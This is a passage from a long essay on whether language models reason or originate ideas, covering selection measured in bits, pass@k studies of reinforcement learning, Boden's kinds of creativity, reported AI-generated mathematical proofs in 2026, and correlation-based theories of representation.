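The first three steps are sound. Yudkowsky makes the same inference when he says that highly optimised events are strong evidence of an optimising process. One objection in the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power* is that improbability under chance isn't enough, because we must also ask how probable the result is if there is an optimiser. If any optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits is evidence against an optimiser. At 375 bits, chance is not a credible explanation, so the objection barely weakens the third step. But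 it does weaken the fourth, because other kinds of selection, such as copying, would also produce fluent text almost every time.

It's easy to build generators that score well without reasoning. A program that always prints "The museum is closed on Mondays" has a hit rate of 100%. So does a program that fills in the template "[Town] will be [sunny] this afternoon, with a high of [18] degrees". With 1,000 towns, ten kinds of weather and forty temperatures, it can produce 400,000 different sentences, all of them meaningful. If it fills in the template from a good forecast, most of the sentences it prints will also be true. News agencies publish company earnings reports that software writes in much the same way.

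People who plainly reason can have low hit rates. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials never reach the market, and researchers discard many more candidates before trials begin. A mathematician may fill a notebook with failed attempts at one proof. These people miss often because their problems are difficult, and they could raise their rates by choosing easier ones. So a high hit rate is neither sufficient nor necessary for reasoning.

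Yudkowsky has a similar worry about his own measure. A coin that always lands heads shows 30 bits of selection after 30 tosses, but we needn't suppose that it wants anything, because "it always comes up heads" predicts just as much. He argues that talk of optimisation is useful when we can't predict the steps a system will take but can predict where it will end up. For example, we can't predict which turns someone will take when driving across a city full of road closures, but we expect them to arrive. The museum program doesn't meet this condition, because anyone who reads its code can predict all of its behaviour.

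A better test would first require varied output. The museum program has only one output, so its intelligence density on Choi's measure is zero, since log 1 = 0. Choi treats a river in much the same way because, although it responds to endless different slopes, its flow down a slope of 31 degrees is almost entirely predictable from its flow at 30. The weather program scores only slightly better, because any two of its forecasts are nearly the same sentence.

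The test should also use inputs that neither the builders nor the training data already covered. This rules out stored answers, but the weather program can still handle a temperature it has never printed, because it can use the same procedure as before. So the targets must also be hard, meaning that no simple rule can produce them.

A task isn't necessarily hard just because few possible outputs would satisfy it, as another commenter on Yudkowsky's post shows with two examples. The first task is to write ten million bits so that no two neighbours are equal. Only two strings qualify, so success takes 9,999,999 bits of selection, yet a few lines of code can do it. The second is to write ten million bits that play as a pleasant song. Far more strings qualify, so this takes fewer bits of selection, but it's much more difficult. Yudkowsky replies that the first task seems easy only because we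 spot the short program at once, and that someone trying strings at random would find it harder than the second. He therefore wants to define "impressiveness" separately, with selection as one part of the definition. That seems right, and it means that a large number of bits can't show on its own that a problem required thought.

### Where the selection took place

Even on varied, unfamiliar and hard tasks, the selection may have happened somewhere other than in the generator. In Shannon's letter-pair method, the book's author put the letters in a sensible order. A third commenter imagines giving a fool the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The fool can now bring about things that Einstein can't, without being any cleverer. A leaked test question likewise lets a language model answer correctly without being any more capable, because whoever wrote the answer did the selecting.

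A language model with untrained, random weights produces something close to random tokens. Nearly all of its later fluency therefore comes from training, which draws on choices made by the people who wrote the training text. But a program can still have work to do when it runs. Yudkowsky discusses the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers built it once, but it had to search for good moves in every game. The programmers hadn't chosen those moves, and most of them couldn't have. In contrast, the builders of Block's machine chose every reply in advance. If a language model correctly answers a question that nobody had asked before, no author chose that answer in advance, so at least the last part of the selection happened as the model ran.

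Users also raise the hit rate when they select among outputs. Someone who asks for sixteen drafts and publishes the best one deserves part of the credit for the result. Picking the best of k outputs can multiply the hit rate by at most k, so it adds at most log₂ k bits, or four bits for sixteen drafts. That is small compared with the hundreds of bits in fluent text, but it may determine whether a published proof is right or wrong. It's therefore reasonable to ask people who share an impressive answer online how many others they discarded.

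### What many attempts reveal

For some tasks a machine can do the picking. A set of software tests, for example, can try thousands of candidate programs and keep one that works. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The average of this over a set of problems is the model's coverage, also known as pass@k.

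In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage on five sets of mathematics and programming problems, with up to 10,000 attempts at each problem. One set was SWE-bench Lite, 300 issues that users reported in Python projects. The researchers gave the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct tools for searching and editing the code, let it try each issue 250 times, and ran each project's own tests on the results. It solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system of the time solved 43% with one attempt. By the formula above, using the tests to pick a solution added log₂(56/15.9), or about 1.8 bits.

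*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) reanalyses the same attempts, leaving out 34 issues whose tests sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code. The share of issues still unsolved after k attempts fell roughly in proportion to k^(−0.12), so ten times as many attempts reduced that share by only about a quarter.

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, even if nobody could tell which one. Brown and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, covered 82.9% of a set of competition mathematics problems with 100 attempts and 98.4% with 10,000. They then tried to pick the right answer without looking it up, either by taking the most common answer or by having another model score the attempts. With the same increase in attempts, the best result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%, so these methods failed to identify most of the extra correct answers.

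Some of those answers may also have been guesses. The AIME, an American school mathematics contest that researchers often use to test models, only has whole-number answers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses uniformly has a coverage of 1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴, or about 64%, after 1,024 attempts. Guessing may also have helped Brown and colleagues' weakest models. The coverage of Pythia-160M, a tiny model from 2023, rose from 0.27% to 57% on the competition mathematics problems, where only the final answer counted. But no Pythia model of any size solved any of the programming contest problems in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models were trained on too little code. Guessing would also explain the contrast, since many of the mathematics answers are small numbers and a working program is almost impossible to guess.

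Rare successes can be good evidence of ability, provided that the target is too narrow to hit by luck. Bits are a way to measure how narrow it is. A generator that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts falls about ten bits short of one that always succeeds. If there are only 1,000 possible answers, picking the right one takes only about ten bits, so random guessing would succeed as often and the success is no evidence of ability. Picking out a working program of several hundred characters takes hundreds of bits or more, so a model that writes one in every 1,000 attempts still supplies all but about ten of them.

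Another check is to read the model's reasoning. Brown and colleagues graded 105 chains of thought in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached correct answers to school word problems, and found more than 90% valid. On the problems the model got right less than a tenth of the time, 11 of 15 chains were valid, and three of the other four were for one problem with a wrong answer key. So most of this model's rare successes on these fairly easy problems weren't lucky guesses.

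### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers has this kind of selection built in. Models trained this way do much better on a first attempt. Either they have learned to solve new problems, or they now more often give answers they could already reach before this training.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning, using mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion weights led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. In one training run, accuracy on a single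 attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, a gain of 0.7 bits, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

Yue and colleagues checked whether the base model had reached its correct answers by guessing. They read the chains of thought behind correct answers to the hardest word problems it had solved, and found at least one valid chain for 24 of 25. For the hardest AIME problems, they found one for five of six, after setting aside one unclear case. The programming results, which are difficult to explain by guessing, showed the same pattern. They also used a base model to assign probabilities to solutions written by its trained version, and found them about as probable as the base model's own most typical solutions. This suggests that the trained version was using reasoning the base model was already likely to produce, but the comparison covered only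 two problems. In contrast, training on worked solutions from a stronger model raised coverage at every number of attempts.

Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model more efficient without giving it new ways to reason. The strictest version of this claim can't be quite right, because a language model normally gives every token some probability above zero, so with unlimited attempts it could produce any output. They acknowledge this and reply that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a realistic number. The dispute is therefore about what a model can do in a reasonable number of attempts, and what should count as doing it.

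Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, count an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. On ordinary coverage, they found, as Yue and colleagues had, that the base model overtakes the trained one as attempts increase. On the stricter score, a trained 32-billion-weight model stayed clearly ahead of its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 problems came out after the base model's training data ended, so it couldn't have memorised them. The gap was smaller on easier sets, where the base model soon found valid solutions too, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

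Wen and colleagues explain that checking only a model's answers during training can improve its reasoning because valid chains of reasoning reach the right answer more often than flawed ones. If valid chains did so 90% of the time and flawed chains 10% of the time, for example, rewarding right answers would mostly reward valid chains, making them more common. They admit that when a flawed method reliably gives right answers, training strengthens that method instead.

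Another language model judged the chains in this study, because there were far too many for people to read. The researchers had it judge each chain several times and checked some difficult cases by hand. But that model was trained on a reasoning model's solutions, so it may favour solutions written in that style. A chain can also be valid without having produced the answer, a problem discussed in a later section. The stricter score doesn't explain away the programming results of Yue and colleagues, which never depended on lucky final answers. However, Wen and colleagues cite another team whose trained model kept its lead on recent programming problems, so the evidence on code is mixed.

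Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, raise a different objection to the measure, which is that random guessing can score highly on it. In one set of probability problems with only 30 different answers, a base model solved every problem at least once in 8,192 attempts, but uniform guessing would solve about 97% of them in 100. They propose counting the problems that a model solves in at least a fixed share of its attempts. On unfamiliar kinds of mathematics problems, a base model solved 14.9% at least a fifth of the time, but only 1.1% at least four-fifths of the time. After a common form of reinforcement learning, the figures were 22.7% and 12.0%.

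This measure is good at exposing guesses, and it's closer to what a user wants. But it tests what a model can do reliably rather than what it can do at all. Under a high threshold, the mathematician with the notebook of failed attempts would count as unable to prove the theorem. A low threshold on problems that are hard to solve by guessing seems a fairer test of ability.

### When training builds something new

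The training method partly explains the mixed results. A common algorithm gives each attempt a score of (r − average r)/s, where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s is the standard deviation of r across the attempts at that problem. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and s is 0.43, so successes score +1.73 and failures −0.58. If all eight fail, every r equals the average and every attempt scores zero, so the model learns nothing from the problems it can't yet solve.

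Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get around this in five small models. They gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem to find the limit of what it could solve. A teacher then supplied worked solutions to about twenty problems near that limit, and reinforcement learning followed. After three rounds, coverage at 256 attempts was on average 9.8 percentage points above that of the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered it by 0.5 points. Because the method relied on the teacher's solutions, the result doesn't show that a model can achieve this gain by its own trial and error.

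Other experiments suggest that it sometimes can. *KARL* (2026) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to search for information over many steps. Its best result in two attempts beat the base model's best in sixteen, and it solved some training problems that the base model had failed all sixteen times. But the base models in Yue and colleagues' study often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up, so sixteen may have been too few.

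Controlled studies can show more because the researchers decide what the model learns beforehand. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports two outcomes in tasks that combine simpler skills. When a model already had the component skills, the version trained with reinforcement learning kept its lead over the original at up to 512 attempts. When the model had memorised the combined tasks without enough of the component skills, the original matched the version trained with reinforcement learning within 32 attempts. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) finds real gains at 128 attempts only if pretraining hadn't covered the task heavily and the practice problems were just beyond what the model could do. Pretraining covers mathematics and programming heavily, which may be why Yue and colleagues saw no such gains there.

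The stage of training also matters. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to models partway through pretraining. The models then solved more school word problems, whether they had one attempt or 32, but the effect depended on what other training came first. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) also controlled what the model saw in pretraining, to trace which strategies reinforcement learning can later select and strengthen.

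*Primitives and Paths* (2026) concludes that there may be no single answer to whether reinforcement learning creates abilities, because it depends on what the base model can already do. Learning to combine familiar skills in a way the base model would miss in hundreds of attempts is a real gain, even if the model already had every skill. But first-attempt accuracy could rise just as much because the model repeats a familiar solution more often, so we can't tell from that accuracy alone which has happened.

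## How a new idea differs from a lucky or random one

Repeating a familiar solution more reliably isn't the same as having a new idea, and many people doubt that a machine can have one. Ada Lovelace gave the classic reason in her 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the Engine has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do only what we know how to order it to do.

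Turing read this in two ways. It could mean that machines never do anything really new, to which he replied by asking who can be sure that their own original work didn't simply grow from what their teachers planted. It could also mean that machines never surprise us, to which he replied that they often surprised him, usually because he had been careless in working out what they would do. A critic might say that the surprise only shows Turing's creativity in noticing the result. He answered that being surprised by a person or a book takes just as much of a creative act.

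Surprise is a poor test of originality, because dice can surprise us too. A better reply to Lovelace is that a machine can produce results we didn't "know how to order". Deep Blue's programmers knew how to order a search but not which moves it would find, so Lovelace's claim holds for the procedure but not for the result. For a trained network, the claim isn't quite true even of the procedure, because nobody writes the network's rules. Turing expected this, and said that the teacher of a learning machine would often know little about what was going on inside it. A machine's new results might still be luck, or somebody else's work.

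### Boden's three kinds of creativity

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden calls an idea creative if it is new, surprising and valuable. It may be new to history or only to the person who has it, as when a child rediscovers a theorem. She describes three ways to reach a creative idea.

- Combining puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way. Physicists did this when they pictured the atom as a tiny solar system.
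- Exploring means working within an established style or theory to find things that it allows but nobody had noticed. Bach explored the system of musical keys by writing preludes and fugues in all 24 of them.
- Transforming changes a rule of the style or theory, which makes new ideas possible. The inventors of non-Euclidean geometry dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines.

Boden's kinds classify new ideas, but a lucky generator could in principle produce any of them, even the transforming kind, which sounds the furthest from luck. A program that deletes one of Euclid's five postulates at random will drop the parallel postulate a fifth of the time. János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky deserve credit because they worked out, theorem by theorem, what geometry looks like without that postulate.

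Newness alone is even less informative. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that language models produce text that isn't in their training data, but random typing does that too. The more careful sceptics they describe say models only interpolate, meaning they succeed on cases similar to their training examples and become unreliable on other cases. In Boden's terms, such a model could combine ideas and explore familiar ways of thinking but would rarely get beyond them.

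### Blind variation and selection

In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that creative thought works by blind variation and selective retention, as evolution does. The thinker produces many candidate ideas, some test selects the ones that fit, and memory preserves those for later use. "Blind" means that being correct doesn't make a candidate more likely to come up, though some candidates may be more likely than others for other reasons.

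The blogger alkjash, in *Babble* (2018), reports something similar from introspection. Alkjash's thinking seems closer to babbling many random strings and then filtering them by a rule of thumb than to our usual description of rational thought as deliberate and orderly.

If this is right, randomness in a generator doesn't rule out new ideas. A language model picks its words partly at random, but on Campbell's view a poet finds the next line in much the same way. We should ask instead who or what selects which results to keep.

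However, good thinkers' first guesses are far from blind. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot had chess players think aloud about difficult positions, and found that grandmasters didn't examine many more moves than weaker experts but mostly started with better ones. Even slight guidance can save an enormous amount of searching. Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) describes an imaginary safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A blind search of the 100¹⁰ combinations takes about 5 × 10¹⁹ tries on average. If each dial clicks faintly at its correct setting, a burglar can solve the dials one at a time, in about 50 tries each, or 500 altogether.

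Campbell answered that the guidance came from earlier trial and error. Somebody had to discover that clicks matter, and a grandmaster has learned from thousands of games. That may be true, but it would mean only that the earlier trials were blind. The grandmaster's guess today is still informed. A language model's guesses are informed too, because training has already strengthened what worked and weakened what didn't.

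A blind generator also needs a far better filter. Suppose that a share h of its ideas are good, and that the filter passes every good idea along with a share f of the bad ones. Then the share of good ideas among those that pass is

h / (h + (1 − h)f)

| Share of ideas that are good | Filter passes 1% of bad ideas | Filter passes 0.01% of bad ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 91% |
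| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 1% |

Someone who is usually right must have a good generator of ideas, a good filter for them, or both. A reader of alkjash's *more babble* makes this point about the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced formulas very quickly. The reader says Ramanujan was right so often that his filter was probably amazing too.

### Four marks of more than luck

These considerations suggest four signs that a generator didn't just get lucky with an idea.

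1. It beats chance. The generator produces good answers to this problem more often than it would if it ignored the problem.
2. It can sort. It can tell this idea from its own bad ones.
3. It can explain. It can say why the idea works.
4. It can extend. It can adapt the idea to a related problem or build something further on it.

A monkey that types a sonnet by chance has not had a new idea. It was just as likely to type the same letters if someone had asked for a shopping list, and it would keep typing without recognizing what it had produced. A reader who picks the sonnet out of the monkey's pages does all the selecting.

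A dream is a harder case. In about 1920, the physiologist Otto Loewi dreamed of an experiment, woke up and wrote it down, but couldn't read his note in the morning. The next night the idea came back, and he went straight to his laboratory. He slowed one frog's heart by stimulating its nerve, then transferred the fluid from around that heart to a second heart, which also slowed. The nerve was evidently releasing a chemical that slowed the heart.

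The marks apply to the whole person over time, and Loewi's dream was just one stage. He couldn't sort or explain anything while asleep, but he could do both once he was awake. He knew at once that this idea was worth getting up to test, he could say what each outcome would mean, and he spent years extending the result. He had also suspected since 1903 that nerves might act through chemicals, so he was much more likely to have this dream than almost anyone else.

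No single mark settles whether an idea was lucky or random. Ramanujan sent the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy pages of formulas with hardly any proofs, and said that a goddess had revealed some of his results. He explained his work poorly, at least by Hardy's standards, but nobody thinks he was guessing. Explanation can also be the easiest mark to fake, since a fluent writer can explain plausibly why a bad idea works.

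### Research ideas that nobody has tested

Most research ideas can't be checked quickly, so a person or model generating them has to sort them by judgment. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto asked 49 researchers to write one proposal each on an assigned topic in language technology, and had a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet write proposals on the same topics. A model then rewrote all the proposals in one style so that the writing wouldn't reveal their origin, and 79 researchers reviewed them blind.

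Reviewers rated the model's ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the people's ideas. The difference was statistically significant, but most of the people had come up with their ideas on the spot and didn't consider them their best.

The model was far less impressive at sorting ideas. The system wrote 4,000 short ideas for each topic, but only about 200 of them were distinct. When models judged which proposals were good, the best one agreed with the expert reviewers about 53% of the time, and chance agreement would be 50%. But the reviewers agreed with each other only about 56% of the time, so perhaps nobody can sort untested ideas well.

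The same team therefore had researchers carry out the ideas in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025). Each of 43 researchers received a human or model idea at random, spent more than 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper. Other experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. The first study had measured how good the ideas looked in writing, and a system trained on papers should be best at producing ideas that read well.

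Some of the ideas may not have been new either. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for copying in 50 research proposals written by language models. The experts found that 24% of the proposals paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it. Ordinary reviewers assume good faith and don't usually look for copying, and the automatic plagiarism detectors that Gupta and Pruthi tried missed much of it.

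A similar confusion arose in October 2025, when an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the problems came from a website run by Thomas Bloom, who lists a problem as open if he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom had missed, which was useful, but the ideas came from the people who had published them.

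### Programs with an outside checker

A language model's weakness at telling good ideas from bad matters much less when a computer can score the ideas automatically. In 2023 Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind described FunSearch, which pairs a language model with a scoring program. One task was to choose as many points as possible from an eight-dimensional grid, with three positions along each dimension, so that no three lie on a line. FunSearch shows the model some of the best programs for building such sets, and the model writes a new one. The scorer runs the new program, discards it if it breaks the rules, and otherwise adds it to the pool for later prompts. A search takes around a million suggestions. The best program built a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496.

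DeepMind's later system AlphaEvolve (2025) worked on more than 50 mathematical problems in much the same way. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%.

These systems easily beat chance, and their guesses draw on earlier successes included in each prompt. But the language model that proposes the programs doesn't have to distinguish good ones from bad ones, because the scorer does that. It didn't have to explain the programs either, and people did much of that work. The DeepMind researchers read some of FunSearch's programs, noticed a symmetry that one program exploited, and used it to narrow the search and get a better result on a related problem.

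One could reasonably count the model and the scorer together as the generator, because a mathematician who checks a conjecture on a computer still gets credit for it. The combined system can sort good ideas from bad ones, but only on problems for which someone has written a scorer.

### Hundreds of proofs at once

Lean can be used to score proofs for almost any mathematical problem. It is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Someone has to translate the proof into Lean first, which used to be slow work for people, but models can now do much of it.

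An early test of proofs without such a check came in February 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* reports that eleven leading mathematicians took ten problems from their own unpublished research and gave AI systems a week to solve them. None of the problems had appeared on the internet, so a model couldn't look up the answers. OpenAI first claimed that its internal model had probably solved six, then withdrew one. Five correct proofs would be far too many to explain by luck, but neither the company nor its model had identified the bad proof before OpenAI announced its claim.

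OpenAI then published a much larger collection on 6 October 2026. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and it released 722 manuscripts on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems posed. The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* notes that nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt. OpenAI therefore didn't get them by picking the best of thousands of attempts at each problem. Blind search would almost never produce a correct proof this long, so if even a fraction of these proofs are right, the model does far better than chance.

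The exact hit rate is less certain, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant and hasn't listed the problems the model failed to solve. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish those too. Some of the questions are so specific that several mathematicians suspect the model generated them itself. If so, it may have chosen questions it could answer, which would raise its hit rate. But coming up with a question worth answering is also a kind of creativity.

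About 42% of the 372 main results, or roughly 156, came with a Lean proof, a share Infobae also reported in late November. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026) and revised fourteen others. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects errors, some perhaps serious, in those without a Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found seven relevant and only one formally verified (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026).

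Accounts differ on who caught the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI told reporters an internal audit had found the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts. If the model had found the error itself, that would be some evidence that it can tell good results from bad ones, but finding it before publication would have been better evidence. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee says she asked GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, about one of the high-profile results, and its reply called the result "a serious hallucination". Either the unreleased model had produced a bad proof without detecting the error, or GPT-5.6 Sol had rejected a good one.

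### What a checked proof leaves open

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes its formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. Leech and colleagues pointed out on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean versions matched the original problems. A similar issue arose later that month, when OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as a consistent mathematical theory. The mathematician Peter Woit argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the proof establishes only a weak form of existence. The official description of the prize problem explicitly says that this form alone does not count as a solution.

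A proof can also be correct while the explanation published with it describes something else. In September OpenAI published a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge later found that the Lean proof didn't match the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two different proofs. If so, readers can't learn from the paper why the checked Lean proof works.

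Mathematicians have had mixed experiences with the October manuscripts. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop. A senior colleague of Lee's found one so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he read were better at citing other people's work. The number theorist Dongryul Kim told the Financial Times that one result, a special case of the Hodge conjecture in geometry, had simplified his research, but that he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof (72news.ru's *FT*, 2026).

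The model may be able to explain its proofs even though its papers are unreadable. OpenAI asked for proofs, and a person who solved hundreds of problems in a hurry might also write them up badly. A fairer test would have experts question the model about one proof, including what would go wrong if a particular assumption were false, and compare its answers with the proof.

There is better evidence that the model can extend its ideas, and some of it comes from the failures. The sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two other manuscripts depended on. So the model had built further results on its own earlier one, as a mathematician would, but the earlier one was wrong. When a generator extends an idea, that is good evidence that it can use the idea, but not that the idea is true.

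### The Riemann hypothesis and the question of credit

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He released 17 million lines of Lean code but no readable proof. A day later, two groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified that the statement and the proof were correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

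Luck can't explain this work, and Lean separated the valid arguments from the invalid ones. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how Alpöge and Claude divided the rest. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced it with a series of transformations and Claude determined how many the argument needs. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and says it "far outpaced me" near the end. He also says the method proves a more general version of the hypothesis, which would greatly extend the idea.

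Explaining the proof is the weak point, for the person as much as the machine. Computers have checked it, but no person can yet explain it in full. Alpöge admits that he isn't yet an expert in Claude's parts of the argument, and that his account of them, taken from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". The full machine-written draft is more than 250,000 pages long.

Lovelace would presumably have credited Alpöge, since he directed the work. But he couldn't have ordered Claude to take steps he didn't know, and he says he still hasn't mastered them. So, in Lovelace's terms, no one knew how to order a machine to produce this result.

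It's harder to tell how much of the idea was the machine's own, because the four marks can rule out luck but not borrowing. Ruling out borrowing requires a record of what went into the model. In the case of Navier–Stokes, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. If the allegation were true, the model's proof would still beat chance, and the model might even be able to explain and extend it, but the original idea would be Alpöge and Buckmaster's.

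Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, calls the Riemann proof largely a victory for human mathematics because it relies on structures that people built. In Boden's terms, that would make the proof exploration rather than transformation. But nearly every human proof also relies on such structures, and Alpöge's contribution began with Stepanov's.

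## When a state that correlates with the world represents it

A correct proof doesn't show what happened inside the model that wrote it. One simple theory is that a system thinks if its inner states correlate with states of the world around it. For example, people near a window usually believe it's raining when it is, and rarely believe it when it isn't. The theory is appealing partly because researchers can look for correlations in any system, including a neural network, without first settling what a mind is.

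### Measuring a correlation

Shannon's measure of how closely two things correlate is mutual information, the average amount by which learning one of them reduces your uncertainty about the other. For an outer condition X and an inner state Y, it is

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H(X) is your uncertainty about X before you look at Y. To calculate it, you multiply the probability p of each possible condition of X by −log₂ p and add the results. H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains after you look.

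Suppose a thermometer shows only "warm" or "cold", the room is warm half the time, and the thermometer is right nine times in ten whether the room is warm or cold. Before you read it, your uncertainty about the room is one bit. Afterwards it is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or 0.47 bits, so the thermometer carries 0.53 bits of information about the room.

The figure depends on the room as well as the thermometer. If the room is warm 99% of the time, the same thermometer carries only about 0.025 bits, because the room's state was already easy to predict. Mutual information is also symmetric, so the room carries 0.53 bits about the thermometer, though nobody thinks the room represents the thermometer. A thermometer that is wrong nine times in ten also carries 0.53 bits, since you could reverse its readings. Mutual information measures how closely two things vary together, regardless of whether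 either correctly represents the other.

### Tree rings, smoke and thermostats

Correlation is far too broad a definition of thinking. The widths of a tree's rings correlate with yearly rainfall, but the tree doesn't think about rain. Smoke, an example from *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), carries information about fire but doesn't think either.

Someone could reply that neither the tree nor the smoke does anything with this information. A thermostat does use the information it carries. In older thermostats, a strip made of two metals bends as the room cools, closing a circuit that turns on the furnace. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that we can legitimately ascribe three beliefs to a thermostat: that the room is too hot, that it is too cold, and that it is fine. He admitted that we don't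 need to talk this way to understand a thermostat, but he chose such a simple machine because it makes clear what ascribing a belief involves.

Even if McCarthy is right that the thermostat has three beliefs, it can't infer anything from them. It can't combine "too cold" with anything else to conclude that someone has left a window open. Thinking, in the sense that matters here, requires moving from states that are about something to further states, which the thermostat never does. The philosopher Fred Dretske gave an influential answer to the separate question of whether its states are about the temperature at all.

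### Dretske's three steps

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske builds representation out of correlation.

1. **Indicating.** One thing indicates another if a lawlike connection makes it a reliable sign of the other. Feser (2010) lists some of Dretske's examples: expanding metal indicates a rise in temperature, and spots on the face indicate measles.
2. **Being used because it indicates.** Metal strips bent with the temperature before anyone built a thermostat. An engineer then connected one to a furnace *because* its bending indicates the temperature.
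3. **Having the function of indicating.** The strip now has a job. It is supposed to indicate the temperature, so it represents the temperature even when it is stuck and gets it wrong.

The engineer gave the strip its function, so its aboutness is derived. Dretske also wanted to explain original aboutness, and he thought learning could assign a function without an engineer. Suppose a young blue jay eats a monarch butterfly, which is poisonous, and vomits. The sight of orange and black wings puts the jay into a certain inner state, and from then on that state makes it avoid such butterflies. The state gained this control because it indicated monarchs. If a harmless lookalike later triggers the same state, the jay is mistaken by a standard that no person set.

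### The frog's mistake

Cells in a frog's eye respond to small, dark, moving objects, which helps the frog catch flies. They also respond if an experimenter flicks a pellet past, and the frog may snap at it. This seems like a mistake, but correlation alone gives us no basis for calling it one. The cells' firing correlates with flies, and even better with flies-or-pellets. If a state represents whatever reliably causes it, the cells represent flies-or-pellets, so they represent the pellet correctly. Any apparent error can be removed this way, by adding its cause to what the state represents.

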